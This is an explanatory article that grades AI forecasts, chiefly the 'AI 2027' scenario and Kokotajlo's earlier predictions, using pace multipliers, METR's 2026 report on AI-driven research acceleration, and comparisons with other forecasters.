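Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about the technology. He foresaw each step from text predictors to agents and roughly when it would come, though he told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. These predictions matter more for forecasting AGI than his wrong guess about video games.

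The Diplomacy prediction was right that useful agents would appear around 2025, but companies trained them differently than it expected. A good Diplomacy-playing program came out in 2022, three years early, and didn't lead to those agents. Predicting when companies will achieve something may be easier than predicting how, because they can switch methods if the first one fails.

Kokotajlo's predictions were worst on politics. In 2021 many technology companies openly leaned left and moderated their sites accordingly. He assumed they would use AI to do more of this and that their opponents would build their own internet. Instead, many companies moderated less, some of them moved toward Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

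Some of the predictions are hard to score. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but he gave too few numbers for anyone to say by how much. He isn't certain he was wrong about propaganda, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. He also predicted that customers would push companies to give chatbots more personality. Companies did move away from having chatbots flatly deny any feelings, but Collier doubted that customers were the reason, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

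When Collier asked how much this record should make her trust "AI 2027", he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." "AI 2027" covers fewer years than the earlier story but more technological change, including AI that keeps learning after its release, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. His success in predicting chatbots and agents is only modest evidence that he can predict those changes.

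### How the pace multiplier works

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put more numbers into "AI 2027" partly so that they could use it to forecast. They planned to check later whether events were roughly following the story, estimate how fast reality was moving compared with it, and adjust their dates. That estimate is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed of progress in the story.

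OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when "AI 2027" came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, a little over two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly 0.4 times the scenario's pace. The scenario's authors calculated 0.44.

To adjust the date of an event in the story, one divides the time from publication to the event by the multiplier. The story's takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At a multiplier of 0.65, it would last from month 32 to month 51, which is December 2027 to mid-2029.

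This assumes a constant multiplier. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and allowing for that moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The calculation also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to about 18, though nothing in 2025 showed how fast a takeoff would be.

### The grades for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first full grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. They found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

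| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score was the clearest disappointment, rising only 2.5 points from 72% instead of the predicted 13. Forecasters in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated it, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

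The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as computing power, then across the categories, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, although these made their scenario look worse, because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Computing power was mostly on schedule, but they were much less sure what AI companies would achieve with it.

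The comparison also depends on using the correct baseline curve. METR's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The same measurements gave a ratio of 0.66 when compared with the faulty graph that the team had circulated.

One critic argued that the average hid the most important item, uplift, which here means how much AI speeds up AI research. The multiplier for uplift was only 0.17, and in the story this speedup drives the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mostly changed their minds about where uplift started. AI Futures Project explained that the team wrote the story before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The team's estimate of uplift for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

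An invented example shows how this can produce such a low number. Suppose the authors thought AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025 and predicted 40% by early 2026, but later decide the figures were 3% and 23%. The speedup grew by 20 percentage points, as predicted, but it is only 3 points above the original starting estimate, so the multiplier is 3/20, or 0.15. The lower start is a real delay, since AI has further to go, but it doesn't mean the speedup is growing at 15% of the predicted rate.

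Most of the story's general descriptions of 2025 held up. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents caught on faster than personal assistants. Some predictions were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that companies were already training AI to follow a written specification when the story came out. The story's ending depends on whether an AI is "aligned", meaning that it really has the goals its developers intended. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can't yet check this, though they can check revenue and test scores.

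The grades improved during 2026, to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. Part of the change came from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the missed SWE-bench prediction. Recent figures are a sensible basis for estimating the current pace, but the August grade doesn't cover the whole scenario.

By August the least accurate numerical prediction was for public salience, or how much AI mattered to people. The survey that Lifland and colleagues had chosen showed no increase, though they suspected it was a poor measure. They thought the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. China had apparently not combined its AI projects or given computing power the priority it has in the story. The story's leading company becomes secure against major criminal hackers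 and disloyal employees, but real American companies had not. The predicted gap of six months between American and Chinese models was about right, as the actual gap was around four months by one index.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found that events were about one month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But this means events took six months to cover the scenario's first five, or about 0.8 times the predicted pace, which is within the range the authors gave a year later.

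The difference between the story's year for AGI and its authors' medians can also be expressed as a multiplier. If AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the story, 27 months after publication, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of mid-2028 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.69, and Lifland's median of 2031 to about 0.36. By this rough test, events up to August 2026 were moving at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and about twice as fast as Lifland's, but more slowly than the story.

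That test assumes the rest of the story is as accurate as the beginning. The critic who raised the uplift figure also argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't would make fairly similar predictions until AI became extremely capable. Lifland agreed that decisive evidence might not appear before then, but expected plenty of smaller clues, such as how much AI was already speeding up research.

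### METR's report and the November reversal

The most important evidence so far came in November 2026. From August to October, a small METR team at Anthropic studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

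The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

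Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, which rounds to the same number. In "AI 2027", progress doesn't reach that speed until about five months later, in spring 2027. Events therefore took about 19 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 24, which is roughly 1.26 times the scenario's pace. In February, a closely related measure had been the furthest behind the scenario.

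The result surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. He had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

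They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
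| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. The three trends in employees' estimates, automation and research taste leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would bring SAR forward. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

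The last method starts with thousands of simulated futures from the group's model and keeps only those in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. When the group also required the speedup to be only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this removed runs in which the speedup was growing even faster.

If the model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, the runs that match are unusual. Filtering works well if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but less well if the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the surprise but reached no firm conclusion.

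A forecaster who trusted the August model should also have doubted METR's result more. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more than if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the findings would raise a 4% chance of such a speedup to only about 29%. For the chance to reach 50%, they would have to be 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues could still reasonably accept METR's estimate, because changes to their equations had already moved their dates by years. But doing so meant relying much less on the August model.

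These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same update called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments follow that advice and 2027 ends without SAR, the forecast would not have been wrong.

### How strong the new evidence is

Outsiders can't check most of what METR saw. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its general conclusions, but readers have to decide how far to trust its judgment.

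The public figures alone allow a much smaller speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.4, if AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speedup would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so 1.3 would be at the top of his range.

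The higher figure has large implications for Anthropic's staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would take for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the redacted material. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If AI affects only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup, she uses 2 to 3.
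2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

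This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. It is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls in October.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts those reports. He had largely accepted METR's findings in an earlier article but became less comfortable with that position. He calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them before giving up its best AI models, because adding people has diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, making them 7 times as fast raises output as much as having 49 times as many. A company could then keep one researcher in 49 and produce as much as its full staff would without the models.

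OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's method, that corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This is probably too low for the total effect of AI, because the question compared the newest models with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much.

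He offers another explanation for some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If the latter had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because more productive researchers can make better use of experiments. By that reasoning, though, AI would still indirectly cause the extra spending on computing power.

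The step from SAR to TED-AI may have the least support. METR studied research at an AI company, and its report contains no evidence that automated AI researchers could quickly build systems that outperform experts in every other field. Many people with long timelines expect a delay at this step, for example because AI companies lack data on other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it closely. His objection applies directly to the 35–65% estimate for TED-AI and has little effect on the forecast for SAR.

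He also points out that Google DeepMind's newest models had caught up with those of its rivals, although its published results on research automation didn't resemble Anthropic's. This would be surprising if AI-driven research already gave a company a decisive advantage. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which outsiders can't compare.

Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and expected something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thought some people were overreacting but should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

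### How other forecasters did

A scenario that runs 10–30% too fast may still be better than the alternatives. In October 2026, before METR's report, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events.

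| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
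| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On both tests in the table, Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel, so the typical panelist missed by even more. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to eighteen months for them would have done well.

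Todd ranked "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts, although he noted that it represented a most likely outcome (a mode). Even this aggressive scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

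Many of these results have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he was too low on several measures. Someone who had bet on the faster trend would have scored well on all of them, but that would be closer to one successful prediction than to five separate ones.

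### What a handful of scenarios can prove

There are very few detailed AI scenarios to score, and people mostly remember the ones that did well. Nobody knows how many people wrote stories like Kokotajlo's in 2021. If 50 did, and each story had a 5% chance of matching events as closely as his did by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 92%.

This is a smaller problem for "AI 2027". It became famous within weeks of its publication, before most of its predictions came due, so people would have remembered its failures too. The same is true of "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would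 change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own story and chose which predictions to count, how to measure them and how to average the results. They published the spreadsheet, reported averages they didn't prefer and admitted several misses, but an independent grader working from rules written in April 2025 would be more convincing. Grading after the fact can't avoid such choices entirely, because much of the story is prose. For example, a grader has to decide how many Slack messages coding agents must receive for a sentence about those messages to count as true.

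The arrival year will eventually provide a cleaner test, but some outcomes would be stronger evidence than others. Kokotajlo originally gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, while a skeptic might have given 5%. If AGI arrives by then, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome eight times as much probability as the skeptic. If it doesn't, the skeptic will have given the outcome 95% and Kokotajlo 60%, so the skeptic's probability will be only about 1.6 times as high. The absence of AGI by the end of 2027 would therefore make the title wrong but would be fairly weak evidence against the forecast behind it.
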